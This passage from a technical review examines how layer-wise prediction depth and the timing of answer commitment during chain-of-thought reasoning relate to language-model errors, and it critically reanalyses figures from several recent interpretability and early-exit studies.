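| 0.23 (the mean of all 85) | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 0.48 (about the highest) | 1.09 | 0.78 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a random wrong answer would settle later than a random right one about two times in three. Using depth to classify single answers as right or wrong would succeed about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The conversion also depends on how common errors are. If only 10% of the answers were wrong, a correlation of 0.3 would mean an AUROC of 0.77, because the same difference in depth produces a smaller correlation when one group is small. These figures are approximate because real prediction depths are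 whole numbers that bunch at a few layers.

The calculation also helps explain why the plotted curves are nearly identical despite the correlations. Two bell curves 0.63 standard deviations apart share about three quarters of their area, so a difference of that size is easy to miss on a plot. The plotted curves also average over all the datasets, and mixing different types of question can hide a link that exists within each type.

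The correlations are weak, but nearly all have the same sign, and the paper calls them consistent, so "null" is the wrong word for the result. They rule out a strong general signal, at least for these models when they answer without reasoning. They don't show whether depth adds any information about errors beyond the model's final confidence, which was already lower for wrong answers.

The researchers also looked at whether the gap in depth between right and wrong answers grows with the model's skill at a task, measured by Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for guessing. The gap tended to be larger on datasets the model handled better. This trend was statistically significant for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, not quite significant for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (p = 0.06), and absent in the two larger models. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that more competent models adapt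 their use of layers to uncertainty.

Lucky guesses could also explain the small gap. On a dataset where a model mostly guesses, many of its right answers are lucky, and the model would process those in the same way as its wrong ones. The gap would then be close to zero even if the model always used more layers for answers it was unsure of.

### Harder questions and later layers

Wrong answers are only a rough guide to difficulty, since a model can fail an easy question and guess a hard one correctly. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty directly by varying the number of family relations a model had to combine, from 2 to 10. They generated short stories in which each sentence stated one relation, and the model had to supply the last word of a sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". They applied the logit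 lens to pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters.

In most of the smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for short and long chains. In the largest ones, including Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it started to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Earlier studies had found no such difference. The team suggests this may be because those studies defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many tokens of an answer.

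A hard question can take more layers without delaying the answer, however, because the model can start work on it at an earlier layer. Curth and colleagues tested this by changing one relation in a story and then restoring the original activations at one layer and one word at a time. If this brought back the original answer, the information about that relation was still at that word at that layer. In longer stories, the information moved to later words at earlier layers than in shorter ones.

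Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task in two ways, and the training method made a large difference. When training could change every weight, accuracy on longer chains rose later in the network, especially in the larger models. But these models lost their general ability to write text, and they did worse on chains longer than those in training. When training changed only the attention parts, through small added matrices, the models learned the task just as well and kept their language ability, but the layer at which the answer emerged hardly depended on the length of the chain. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model uses some of its layers for ordinary language processing and so has fewer left for hard questions. That would help explain why depth is such a weak sign of difficulty in the models people use.

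One of their results shows that a late change can have little to do with reasoning. On the longest chains, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy in its middle layers but fell to 10% at the last layer, where its top token was often a fill-in-the-blank line. The team thinks this is partly because the model is meant for prompts in a different format. Prediction depth would again record a late commitment, although the model's top token had often been correct in earlier layers.

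### A fixed layer for the decision

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, argue that each model chooses between multiple-choice options at a particular layer. They gave four models 100 questions from each of four datasets and used the logit lens to rank the four option letters at every layer. The hard decision layer is where the average rank of the eventual answer improves most. For Qwen3-4B, it was layer 25 of 36 on all four datasets. On everyday-knowledge questions, the model's accuracy was 0.26 before that layer, about chance, and 0.87 after it.

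| Model | Hard decision layer | Share of the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 (23 on SuperGPQA) | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 69% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 (33 on SuperGPQA) | 80% |

The layer stayed the same when the researchers offered three or five options, or labelled the options with numerals. Fine-tuning moved it in only one of eight cases.

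Prediction depth can separate right answers from wrong ones only if questions settle at different layers. The hard decision layer is an average over 100 questions, so each dataset gets one layer even if individual questions settle at different ones. How much they differ seems to depend on the model. In Qwen3-4B, the eventual answer had an average rank of 1.04 at the decision layer on QASC, so it was already first on almost every question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average rank was 1.42 on QASC and 1.97 on MMLU-Pro, a harder dataset, so many answers had not yet settled.

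Late changes in Llama-3.1-8B often improved its answers. Its accuracy on everyday-knowledge questions was 0.63 after the decision layer and 0.80 at the last layer, so many of its late-settling answers were right. The exception was SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where the decision layer moved from 18 to 23 and the later layers lowered accuracy from 0.41 to 0.32. With only 100 questions, part of that fall could be chance. After fine-tuning, the decision layer was back at 18, and the later layers raised accuracy from 0.31 to 0.40.

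These experiments measure when a model settles on a letter, which may come after it settles on an answer. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, avoided letters by asking 2,256 open questions with short answers, such as a person's country of citizenship. For each answer, Rana averaged a model's activations over all the questions to which it gave that answer, then compared the activations for new questions with these averages at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest average belonged to the model's own answer for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. The same model's decision layer for letters was usually 18.

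The models also used this information. Rana took questions that the models had got wrong and shifted their activations from the average for the wrong answer to the average for the right one. Shifts made before the jump corrected at most 1% of the answers. Shifts near the end of the network corrected 83% to 97%, depending on the model, while random shifts of the same size corrected only 2% to 4%.

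Whether the model was right or wrong, a question's activations lay close to the average for the answer it gave. Rana divided errors into near misses, in which the model picks the right answer when it sees a list of options, and real gaps in its knowledge. At the layer of the jump, the right answer's average was typically the nearest or second nearest to the activations for near misses, and between fourth and eighth nearest for gaps. This rank separated the two kinds of error with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.66 for the model's confidence. The method requires knowing the right answer, so it can't detect errors in practice. But the result suggests that how the answers rank at a given layer may reveal more about an error than the layer at which the model settles on one.

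### Using the whole trajectory

Prediction depth reduces a trajectory of dozens of layers to a single number. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) instead recorded, at every layer, how spread out the lens's prediction was and the rank and probability it gave the word the model eventually produced. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict from these measurements whether an answer was correct. Across six models, the logit lens version reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on trivia questions and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions.

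For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* gives a correlation of 0.217 for prediction depth alone, which converts to an AUROC of about 0.62. The random forest with tuned lens features reached 0.77 for the same model and dataset. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and selections of questions, but the difference suggests that prediction depth leaves out a good deal of the trajectory's information about errors.

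Some of that information is ordinary confidence. On the trivia questions, the most useful features in every model came from the last layer, where they measure how sure the model is of its output. But classifiers that used only the earlier layers did better than classifiers that used only the last one, so the earlier layers do add information. It is unclear whether that information includes timing, because Liu and colleagues did not test timing separately. The features include the rank of the output word at every layer, so a classifier could use them to reconstruct roughly when the answer settled.

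In *LayerLens*, a master's project, Rathi (2026) built a score from the shape of the correct next word's trajectory through the layers: how steadily it rises in rank, how early it enters the top 100, and how many layers it spends in the top 10. On 32,453 tokens of ordinary text, using a small Qwen3 model, the score predicted whether the model got the next word right with an AUROC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the model's final probability.

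This is only weak evidence for trajectories. The score follows the correct word, so nobody can calculate it without already knowing the answer. That also gives the score an advantage, because a word that spends many layers in the top 10 is more likely to finish first, and a lead of 0.037 is small given that advantage. When the model's probability was between 0.4 and 0.6, where another signal would be most useful, the trajectory score had an AUROC of only 0.60, compared with 0.84 for the final probability. A fair test would follow the word that the model is about to produce.

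Rathi also found that words which climbed only in the last quarter of the layers were wrong 86.1% of the time, even when synonyms counted as correct, which matches the general tendency for late answers to be wrong. But these words had an average final probability of 0.035, compared with 0.166 for words that rose steadily from early on, so many of them could also have been flagged from their final probability alone.

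### Late tokens in correct reasoning

One study seems to show the opposite, that late settling goes with right answers. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked at every token in long solutions to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They call a token "deep-thinking" if the lens's prediction does not come close to the final one until the last 15% of layers. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a solution. Solutions with a higher ratio were more often correct in 30 of the 32 combinations of eight model variants and four problem sets, with an average correlation of 0.687.

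That figure isn't comparable with the correlations above, because Chen and colleagues sorted the solutions into five groups by their ratio and correlated the ratio with each group's average accuracy. Averaging removes almost all the variation between individual solutions. Suppose accuracy rose evenly across five groups of equal size, from 60% to 62%, 64%, 66% and 68%. The correlation between group and average accuracy would be 1, but the correlation between a solution's group and whether it is correct would be only about 0.06.

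The ratio also covers the whole text, not just the answer. Words like "and" and "is" tend to settle early, while the results of calculations settle late. A solution with more calculation and less connecting prose would therefore have a higher ratio even if the model handled each type of word in the same way. In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), more than half of all tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers in five of six models. The share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in GPT-OSS 20B, so a high ratio in one model could be a low one in another.

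Comparing several solutions to the same problem is a better test because it holds difficulty constant. Chen and colleagues generated 48 solutions per problem, kept the half with the highest ratio over their first 50 tokens, and took the most common answer. With GPT-OSS 120B on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, this was 94.7% accurate, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, though the paper elsewhere gives 90.0% for that vote. The competition has only 30 problems, so a gain of two points is less than one problem. The clearer benefit was that the method used about half as much computation, because the model could abandon the other solutions after 50 tokens. On the science questions, selecting by a measure of the model's confidence did slightly better than selecting by the ratio (76.0% compared with 74.7%).

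### Answering a question that has no answer

Sometimes the right response is to decline to answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how models choose between answering and abstaining, on questions that may have no answer or may lack the necessary information. By "commit" they mean giving an answer of any kind, rather than settling on a particular one. They measured the choice just before the model writes its first word:

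Δ = (score of the likeliest word that begins an answer) − (score of the likeliest word that begins an abstention)

A positive Δ means the model is about to answer. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the researchers could divide Δ into contributions from individual attention heads and MLPs. To find which of these components matter, they gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They trained the gates twice, once with a pressure to open them all and once with a pressure to close them. The important components were those whose gates did not follow the pressure, and they made up between 2% and 12% of the total in the ten models tested.

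Components that favour answering were concentrated in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining. On unanswerable questions, the components' contributions pushed the model towards answering through the first 80% of the network, whether it eventually answered or abstained. They then turned sharply towards abstention when the model abstained, but continued to favour answering until about 90% of the way through when it answered. Reading the model at 70% of its depth would therefore show a similar leaning towards answering in both cases.

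Here the late layers prevent errors, whereas in *Overthinking the Truth* they caused them. A model that exited early would lose its chance to abstain, so an early leaning towards an answer is no reason to trust that answer. When the late components were strengthened up to threefold, the model gave false answers to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but it also abstained unnecessarily on 41.5% of answerable ones, up from 32.0%.

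A small classifier given each component's separate contribution did better than either adjustment. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the sign of Δ did, and it reduced unnecessary abstentions to 12.7%. The separate contributions thus held information about unanswerable questions that the model lost by adding them together. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, so it remains open whether a model that names the wrong country has also failed to correct itself in its last layers.

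## How early the answer settles during written reasoning

Prediction depth describes a single token, but a model's answer also settles at some point during written reasoning. Researchers can track this with forced answering, which makes the model answer after every sentence. On many questions the forced answers never change, so the model ends with the answer it would have given without reasoning. On others, the final answer appears partway through and the model goes on writing for hundreds of tokens. This timing is easier to measure than to interpret, because it is unclear whether the remaining text affects the final answer and whether an early forced answer reflects one the model had already reached.

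### Answers that never change

Datta and colleagues used four kinds of task. The multiple-choice questions had four options, and the numeric problems were mathematics questions with an answer one token long. In the search task, the model wrote a query for finding relevant documents, and two queries counted as the same answer if their meanings were close enough by an automatic measure. In the tool-selection task, the model picked one tool from a list. There were 500 numeric problems and 1,000 examples of each other task. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

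| Task | Answer never changes | Same, after smoothing | Tokens after the last switch | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 67.0% | 555 | 35.7% |
| Numeric | 19.4% | 23.5% | 847 | 42.6% |
| Search query | 53.5% | 63.0% | 148 | 64.7% |
| Tool selection | 97.7% | 98.8% | 647 | 41.3% |

The last two columns show unsmoothed readings. The task mattered more than the model. Across four Qwen3 models and GPT-OSS-20B at two effort settings, 8% to 31% of numeric answers never changed, compared with 50% to 68% of multiple-choice answers and 87% to 99% of tool choices.

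Reasoning still helped Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice questions. Without it, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, compared with 60 points on numeric problems. But about 41% of the multiple-choice answers changed at some point, far more than the 15-point gain, so many of the changes didn't improve accuracy. Some answers must have gone from wrong to wrong, from right to wrong, or back to where they started.

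The averages for the share of text after the last switch seem to leave out traces whose answer never changed. Under the paper's formula, that share is 100% for such a trace. Since 98% of tool choices never changed, the average for that task should be close to 100%, but the reported average is 41%. Including the unchanged traces would raise the average to about 73% for multiple-choice questions and 54% for numeric problems, assuming that the paper averaged the shares of individual traces. Leaving them out also helps explain why smoothing raises the multiple-choice average. Smoothing removes brief flips, so traces with no other changes drop out of the average.

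### What the 32% figure averages

The paper's best-known result is that Qwen3-4B changes its answer on only 32% of queries. Its abstract describes this as an average over all the datasets but doesn't give the weights. The possible averages differ widely:

| Method of averaging | Answers that change |
|---|---|
| Smoothed, weighted by number of examples | 31% |
| Smoothed, each task weighted equally | 37% |
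| Unsmoothed, weighted by number of examples | 37% |
| Unsmoothed, each task weighted equally | 43% |
| Smoothed, by number of examples, without tool selection | 43% |
| Unsmoothed, by number of examples, without tool selection | 51% |

The first method comes closest to 32%. Under that method, tool selection provides 1,000 of the 3,500 examples but almost none of the changes, while numeric problems, where most answers change, provide only 500. If we exclude tool selection and use the raw readings, the answer changes about half the time. The 32% therefore depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the model, and a set of only numeric problems would have given 77% to 81%.

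The other headline figure, 760 tokens after the final switch, seems to be weighted differently. Weighting each task equally gives 756 tokens with smoothing, and weighting tasks by their number of examples gives 693.

Datta and colleagues also tried three harder benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and the 2026 AIME (a mathematics competition).

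| Benchmark | Accuracy | Answer never changes | Text after last switch | Same, after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5.2% | 39.2% | 49.9% | 67.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.1% | 35.5% | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| AIME 2026 | 72.7% | 27.2% | 16.4% | 32.9% |

The paper's text gives a range of 32% to 67% for the share of tokens after the last switch. That range is smoothed, and without smoothing it is 16% to 50%. Smoothing makes the most difference for the AIME problems, where it doubles the share.

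Humanity's Last Exam had the most stable answers and by far the lowest accuracy. Since only 5.2% of all answers were right, on at least 34% of the questions the model's answer was wrong and stayed the same from before its first sentence to its last. An answer can therefore stay the same through a long trace and still be wrong. This doesn't show that early answers are worse than late ones, because nearly all the answers on this benchmark were wrong.

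### A jump partway through

Scalena and colleagues studied questions on which reasoning helps. They place commitment at the sentence where confidence rises most, which they call the commitment boundary. In gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the second-largest in the same trace, so the model usually settled on its answer in one step.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the point where a model settles on its answer depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. They used benchmarks ranging from school competition problems to logic puzzles and graduate-level science. Gemma 4 26B settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%.

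A percentage of the trace can be misleading, though, because it depends on how much the model writes after settling. If a model settles at token 200 and stops at token 400, the boundary is at 50%. If it instead continues for another 1,200 tokens to check its answer, the boundary falls to 12.5%, although the model settled at the same token. Gemma's low percentages could mean that it finds answers quickly or that it checks them at length.

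In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) compared Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode on and off. They measured how much of a trace the model needed before most of its attempts to continue from there ended in the right answer. They report that the model reached this point after a smaller share of the trace with thinking on, at 25% compared with 39%. But the thinking traces were about four times as long, so the model reached it later in tokens, at about 720 compared with about 270.

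Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the model started out wrong and reasoning helped a great deal, which also limits what the boundary can show. An answer that never changes can't meet both conditions, because it is either right from the start or still wrong at the end. This selection would have excluded all of the 59% of Qwen3-4B's multiple-choice answers that never changed. The study therefore provides no evidence about answers that a model holds from the beginning, which are the ones most likely to raise a suspicion of rationalization.

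The selection also shapes the pattern before the boundary. Almost all of gpt-oss-20b's traces on the MATH-500 problems started with no confident guess, but the midpoint threshold guarantees this whenever confidence rises over the trace. The later guesses are more informative. Many traces included confident wrong guesses before the boundary, and these traces averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for traces that went straight to the final answer. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to produce the same wrong guesses, which suggests that the readings reflected particular candidates in the model's reasoning and weren't just noise.

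### Changing the text after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. To test this, they corrupted gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems by raising or lowering randomly chosen numbers by up to 5. They then forced the model to answer and checked whether its answer had changed from the original.

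| Numbers corrupted | Answer survives corruption before the boundary | Answer survives corruption after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary did far more damage, but the two conditions differ in more than the location of the errors. When the researchers corrupted the text before the boundary, they deleted everything after it, so the model had only damaged reasoning to work from. When they corrupted the text after the boundary, they left the earlier text intact, and in every trace they kept, that text was enough by itself to produce the original answer. A fairer comparison would be to corrupt the text before the boundary and keep the original text after it, to see whether the later text can repair the damage.

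The tail, the reasoning written after the answer has settled, can still affect the final answer. When half the numbers in the tail were altered, 28% of the answers changed, even though the model still had an intact copy of the earlier reasoning. The model may revise its answer when later checks seem to fail. Alternatively, the tail may restate the answer, in which case the corruption alters the restated number and the model copies it.

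The results fit together if the tail usually confirms the answer but could have overturned it. A person who checks a sum and finds no mistake keeps the total, but would have changed it if they had found one. Cutting off the text after the boundary shows that the tail the model actually wrote made no difference to the answer, but not what a different tail would have done. Scalena and colleagues warn against concluding that the later tokens are useless, since their experiment measured only the effect on a forced final answer.

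The wording of a trace also doesn't show whether the answer is still open. Sentences that began with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it. A monitor that used such words to detect active reconsideration would often be wrong, at least about whether the forced answer is still changing.

### What successful early exit measures

Once the answer has settled, stopping the reasoning should save tokens with little loss of accuracy. Datta and colleagues trained a probe to predict, after each sentence, whether the answer the model would give if forced to stop there matches its eventual final answer. Using one probe for all tasks to decide when to stop cut Qwen3-4B's reasoning on multiple-choice questions by 533 tokens, about 42%, and lowered accuracy by 2.0 points. Stopping at random saved a similar number of tokens but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. On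 numeric problems, stopping with the probe saved 502 tokens and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

Saving more tokens on numeric problems reduced accuracy substantially. The paper's text gives a loss of roughly 4 points for 1,000 tokens saved, but its results list a loss of 19 points for 1,048 tokens. A probe trained only on numeric problems did better, losing 9 points for 1,064 tokens saved.

Scalena and colleagues stopped gpt-oss-20b when their probe detected a final guess. On MATH-500, stopping at the first detection saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full traces' accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. The same probe, trained only on MATH-500 problems, worked less well on the logic puzzles, where stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. Stopping every trace at a fixed percentage of its length did worse on all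 four benchmarks, so the probe does detect something specific to the individual trace.

The 98% is relative to the accuracy of the full traces, which were right on 80% of the MATH-500 problems, so the shortened traces were right on about 78%. Of every 100 answers, about 22 were wrong, and 20 would also have been wrong with the full traces. Early exit preserves the full run's errors, as skipping layers does. On Humanity's Last Exam, an ideal rule that stopped each trace right after its last change of answer would lose no accuracy, but about 95% of its answers would still be wrong.

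The change in accuracy is also a net figure. If stopping early on 100 questions turns 6 right answers into wrong ones and 5 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy falls by only one point even though 11 answers changed. To find out how often the model had settled, researchers would need to report how often the early answer matches the final one, separately for questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. A small loss of accuracy shows that the later text adds little to the score on that set of questions, but not whether early answers are reliable or how questions where the model settles early compare with those where it settles late.

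High confidence at the end of reasoning doesn't show that an answer is correct. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, examined wrong answers that gpt-oss models gave after finishing their reasoning at low or medium effort. In 80% to 100% of these cases, depending on the model and benchmark, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000. When they interrupted high-effort reasoning at the same length, the probability was that low for only 0.3% to 25% of wrong answers. Finishing a trace seems to make a model nearly certain of its choice even when the choice is wrong, so a jump to high confidence may show only that the model has stopped looking for an answer.

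### Whether a forced answer is the model's own conclusion

These estimates of when the answer settles assume that a forced answer reflects the model's current answer. Carlon and colleagues took completed traces from Qwen3-14B and two gpt-oss models, removed the final answers and scored the answer options directly. The top-scoring option matched the model's own answer in 98.3% to 100% of cases, so the method introduces little error at the end of a trace.

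The model's answer can still change while its reasoning is unfinished. The same team stopped Qwen3-14B at various points on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a standard exam benchmark, and made it answer. If a trace had already finished, they used its own answer. Accuracy rose from 50.4% without reasoning to 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192, close to the 76.8% of the full traces. At least a quarter of the answers without reasoning must therefore have differed from the ones the model eventually gave. The forced answers drew on the reasoning so far, since replacing it with the same amount of reasoning about a different question lowered accuracy by about 18 points.

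Wang and Zhu tested each partial trace in two ways. They forced the model to answer, and they also let it continue freely eight times and counted how many continuations ended correctly. With the first 10% of its trace, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode got at least six of the eight continuations right on 70% of the MATH-500 problems, but its forced answer was right on only 34%. They estimate the gap between the two methods at 54 points at this stage, although other counts in the paper put it at 36 to 45. By their estimate, it falls to 9 points halfway through the trace and 5 points 70% of the way through.

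Some of the forced answers look like unfinished work. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, all eight continuations reached −50, but the forced answer was 50. Another problem was to apply the function 2ˣ four times, starting from 1, and take the square root of the result. The continuations gave 256, which is correct, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications.

The model may have worked out the answer during the continuation, which is a simpler explanation than the one in the paper's subtitle, that models "know the answer before they can say it". Continuations that started after the first 10% of a trace averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 that remained in the original, so the model was doing nearly all of the reasoning again.

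Two further results from the same paper support this explanation. On problems the model could solve, eight attempts from scratch did almost as well as eight continuations from the 10% mark (87.6% compared with 89.0%), so the opening of the trace contributed very little. And when Wang and Zhu replaced 30% of the tokens in that opening with random ones, the share of correct continuations fell by only 2.8 points. Such a small drop would also be expected if the model barely needed the opening, though they take it as a sign that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. Their finding that 52% to 88% of tokens come after the answer is "recoverable" therefore mainly reflects how reliably the model can solve the problem, not how early it decides.

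The same reservation applies to their early-exit rule, which replaced the rest of a trace with the majority answer of the eight continuations. The rule raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode from 75.6% to 81.4%, and they attribute the gain to stopping the model before it overwrites a right answer. They report that on the 29 problems the rule corrected, the full trace had reached the right answer and then abandoned it. But the paper defines the rule so that it stops the trace when at least five of the eight continuations are *correct*, which guarantees that the majority answer is correct. In actual use the correct answer is unknown, so a rule could count only how many continuations agree. When Wang and Zhu checked agreement separately, at least six of eight continuations from the 10% mark agreed on 4 of 10 graduate-level science questions that the model had got wrong.

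Carlon and colleagues made a more direct comparison using Qwen3-14B traces that ended in a wrong answer. They cut the traces after 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, then either forced an answer immediately or let the model reason at length again from the cut. The forced answer matched the original wrong answer in 41% to 56% of cases, depending on the benchmark and the cut. When the model continued, without being told how many tokens it had left, it reached the same wrong answer in 37% to 51% of cases and the right one in 27% to 38%. This selection favors difficult cases, and the scoring method missed some options, but the model often reached a different answer from the same text, so in many cases the outcome was clearly still open at the cut.

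The number of tokens written is a poor guide to how far along the reasoning is. The gpt-oss models have low, medium and high effort settings. Carlon and colleagues stopped high-effort reasoning at the length where the same model had finished the same question at a lower setting. In all eight comparisons, the finished lower-effort reasoning was more accurate, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Pro, low effort reached 75.5%, while high effort stopped at the same length reached 49.2%, close to the 48.4% the model scored without reasoning in separate runs. When allowed to finish, high effort often did better than the lower settings.

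Adding a sentence to the prompt can make a model reach a usable answer sooner. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly, its accuracy at 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.7% to 63.5%, and its median trace shrank from 1,083 to 679 tokens. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points in pairs of runs where neither trace had finished. An early commitment time may therefore reflect how the user asked the model to reason as well as how easy the question was for the model.

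## Whether settling early in the reasoning predicts a wrong answer

In many traces, the forced answer matches the final one before the model has written more than a sentence or two. The case for distrusting such answers is an argument from haste:

1. A model that commits early has weighed less evidence.
2. A model that has weighed less evidence makes more errors.
3. So early commitment predicts errors.

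Carlon and colleagues cut reasoning traces short and found good evidence that less reasoning leads to more errors on the same questions. The conclusion, however, compares questions on which the model settles early with different questions on which it settles late. If the model settles early mainly on questions that need little evidence, it can weigh less evidence and still make fewer errors. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that early-settling questions require as much evidence as the others.

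### What an early answer rests on

An early answer also probably doesn't always rest on less evidence. A model can draw on the wording of the question, what it learned in training, and results it has worked out in the trace, but only those results accumulate as the trace gets longer. A model that settles early has written little, but it may still have plenty of evidence from the question and its training.

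Evidence is easier to measure in an agent, a model that searches for documents or uses other tools over several steps. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions about facts that the agent has to look up. The agent attempted each question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. At each step, Mehta and Datta recorded the hidden state (the activations at one layer for the last token) and compared it across runs:

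similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of runs i and j

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. This measure indicates how far separate runs have converged by a fixed step. It doesn't give a commitment time, because it doesn't track changes of answer within a run.

When the states at step 4 were more similar, the runs also varied less in length (r = −0.35). But the overlap in the text the runs had retrieved predicted this variation better (r = −0.63). After Mehta and Datta controlled for that overlap, the similarity of the states was no longer significantly associated with variation in length. Runs that read the same documents apparently end up in similar states and take similar numbers of steps. Early convergence in these agents therefore seems to show mostly that the runs had found the same evidence, rather than less evidence.

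The association came from the 50 easy questions, which asked for yes-or-no comparisons. The correlation was −0.57 on those questions and −0.02 on the hard ones, which required at least two searches. Both figures are correlations with how much the number of steps varied, not with errors.

### Settled agents, right and wrong

Mehta and Datta trained linear probes to predict from the hidden states whether a run would end in the right answer. The probes had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56, so they did no better than guessing. The training data was limited, however, because the agent got 64 questions right in all ten runs and 23 wrong in all ten, leaving only 13 with mixed results. The 988 usable runs therefore amount to not much more than 100 separate examples.

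Mehta and Datta also compared 62 questions that the agent nearly always got right with 21 that it nearly always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. The average similarity at step 4 was 0.903 for the right group and 0.932 for the wrong one. The wrong group had converged slightly more, as the argument from haste predicts, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.278).

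The scoring adds some doubt, because some of the 21 answers marked wrong may have been right but worded unexpectedly. If the agent failed 23 questions in every run, its accuracy can't have been above 77%. In a later experiment on 100 HotpotQA questions, the same agent scored 92.3% under a looser rule that also accepted answers sharing enough words with the reference answer.

That later experiment comes closest of these studies to testing haste directly, because it pushed the agent to settle sooner. At step 3, Mehta and Datta inserted an instruction to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. The states at step 4 became more similar (0.995, compared with 0.922 without the instruction), while accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 92.3%. Accuracy was 90.2% with a neutral passage of the same length, so the instruction to commit did no more harm than the neutral passage. Accuracy was high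 enough to have plenty of room to fall if the instruction had been harmful. But an agent that has committed to a strategy can still change its answer, so the experiment tests haste only indirectly.

### Answers that never change

A model settles earliest when it never abandons the answer it would give without reasoning. *Chain-of-Probe* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) looked for such answers on multiple-choice questions by forcing models to answer after every sentence of their reasoning. On MMLU, several models kept the same answer throughout on nearly half of the questions. These answers were right more often than those that changed, generally by more than 20%.

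This is the opposite of what the argument from haste predicts, but when the reasoning changed the outcome, it still corrected a mistake more often than it introduced one. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model never changes its answer on 100 easy questions and gets 80 right. On 100 harder questions it starts with 35 right answers, then its reasoning corrects 30 wrong ones and spoils 10 right ones, leaving 55 right. The reasoning has raised accuracy on the harder questions by 20 points, yet the answers that changed are still 25 points less accurate than those that didn't.

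Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that models answer early because the questions are easy. But they measure difficulty mainly by the model's own accuracy, so saying that models settle early on easy questions largely restates the finding that early answers are more often right. Their comparison between subjects is better evidence. Answers in science, engineering and mathematics changed more often than answers in other fields, as one would expect if those subjects require more working out.

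This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' comparison task, where wrong answers tended to settle later and in slightly later layers. Still, many of the answers that Qwen3-4B never changed on Humanity's Last Exam were wrong.

Comparing different questions can't rule out that haste does harm on a particular question. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing this, because it chose between traces for the same question. They sampled five traces per question and scored each by its confidence p in its own final answer, from step 0 (before any reasoning) to the last step k:

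score = average of p₀, p₁, …, pₖ + (pₖ − p₀) / k

The average is higher for traces whose final answer was already likely early on, and the added term raises the score when confidence increases. Across seven models and four sets of questions, choosing the trace with the highest score was on average 0.5 to 0.9 points more accurate than taking a majority vote among the five. It was 2 to 4 points more accurate than using a single trace in which the model always took the most probable token. If early confidence tended to lead to wrong answers, choosing traces this way should have reduced accuracy. But confidence late in the trace also raises the score, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

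Changes in confidence did help to find faulty reasoning. On a set of school science questions, GPT-4 found mistakes in the reasoning of about 21% of the model responses that reached the right answer. In the cases Wang and colleagues examined, confidence often dropped sharply at a sentence that contradicted the final answer. In one trace that ended on option C, for example, it dropped at a false statement that supported option A.

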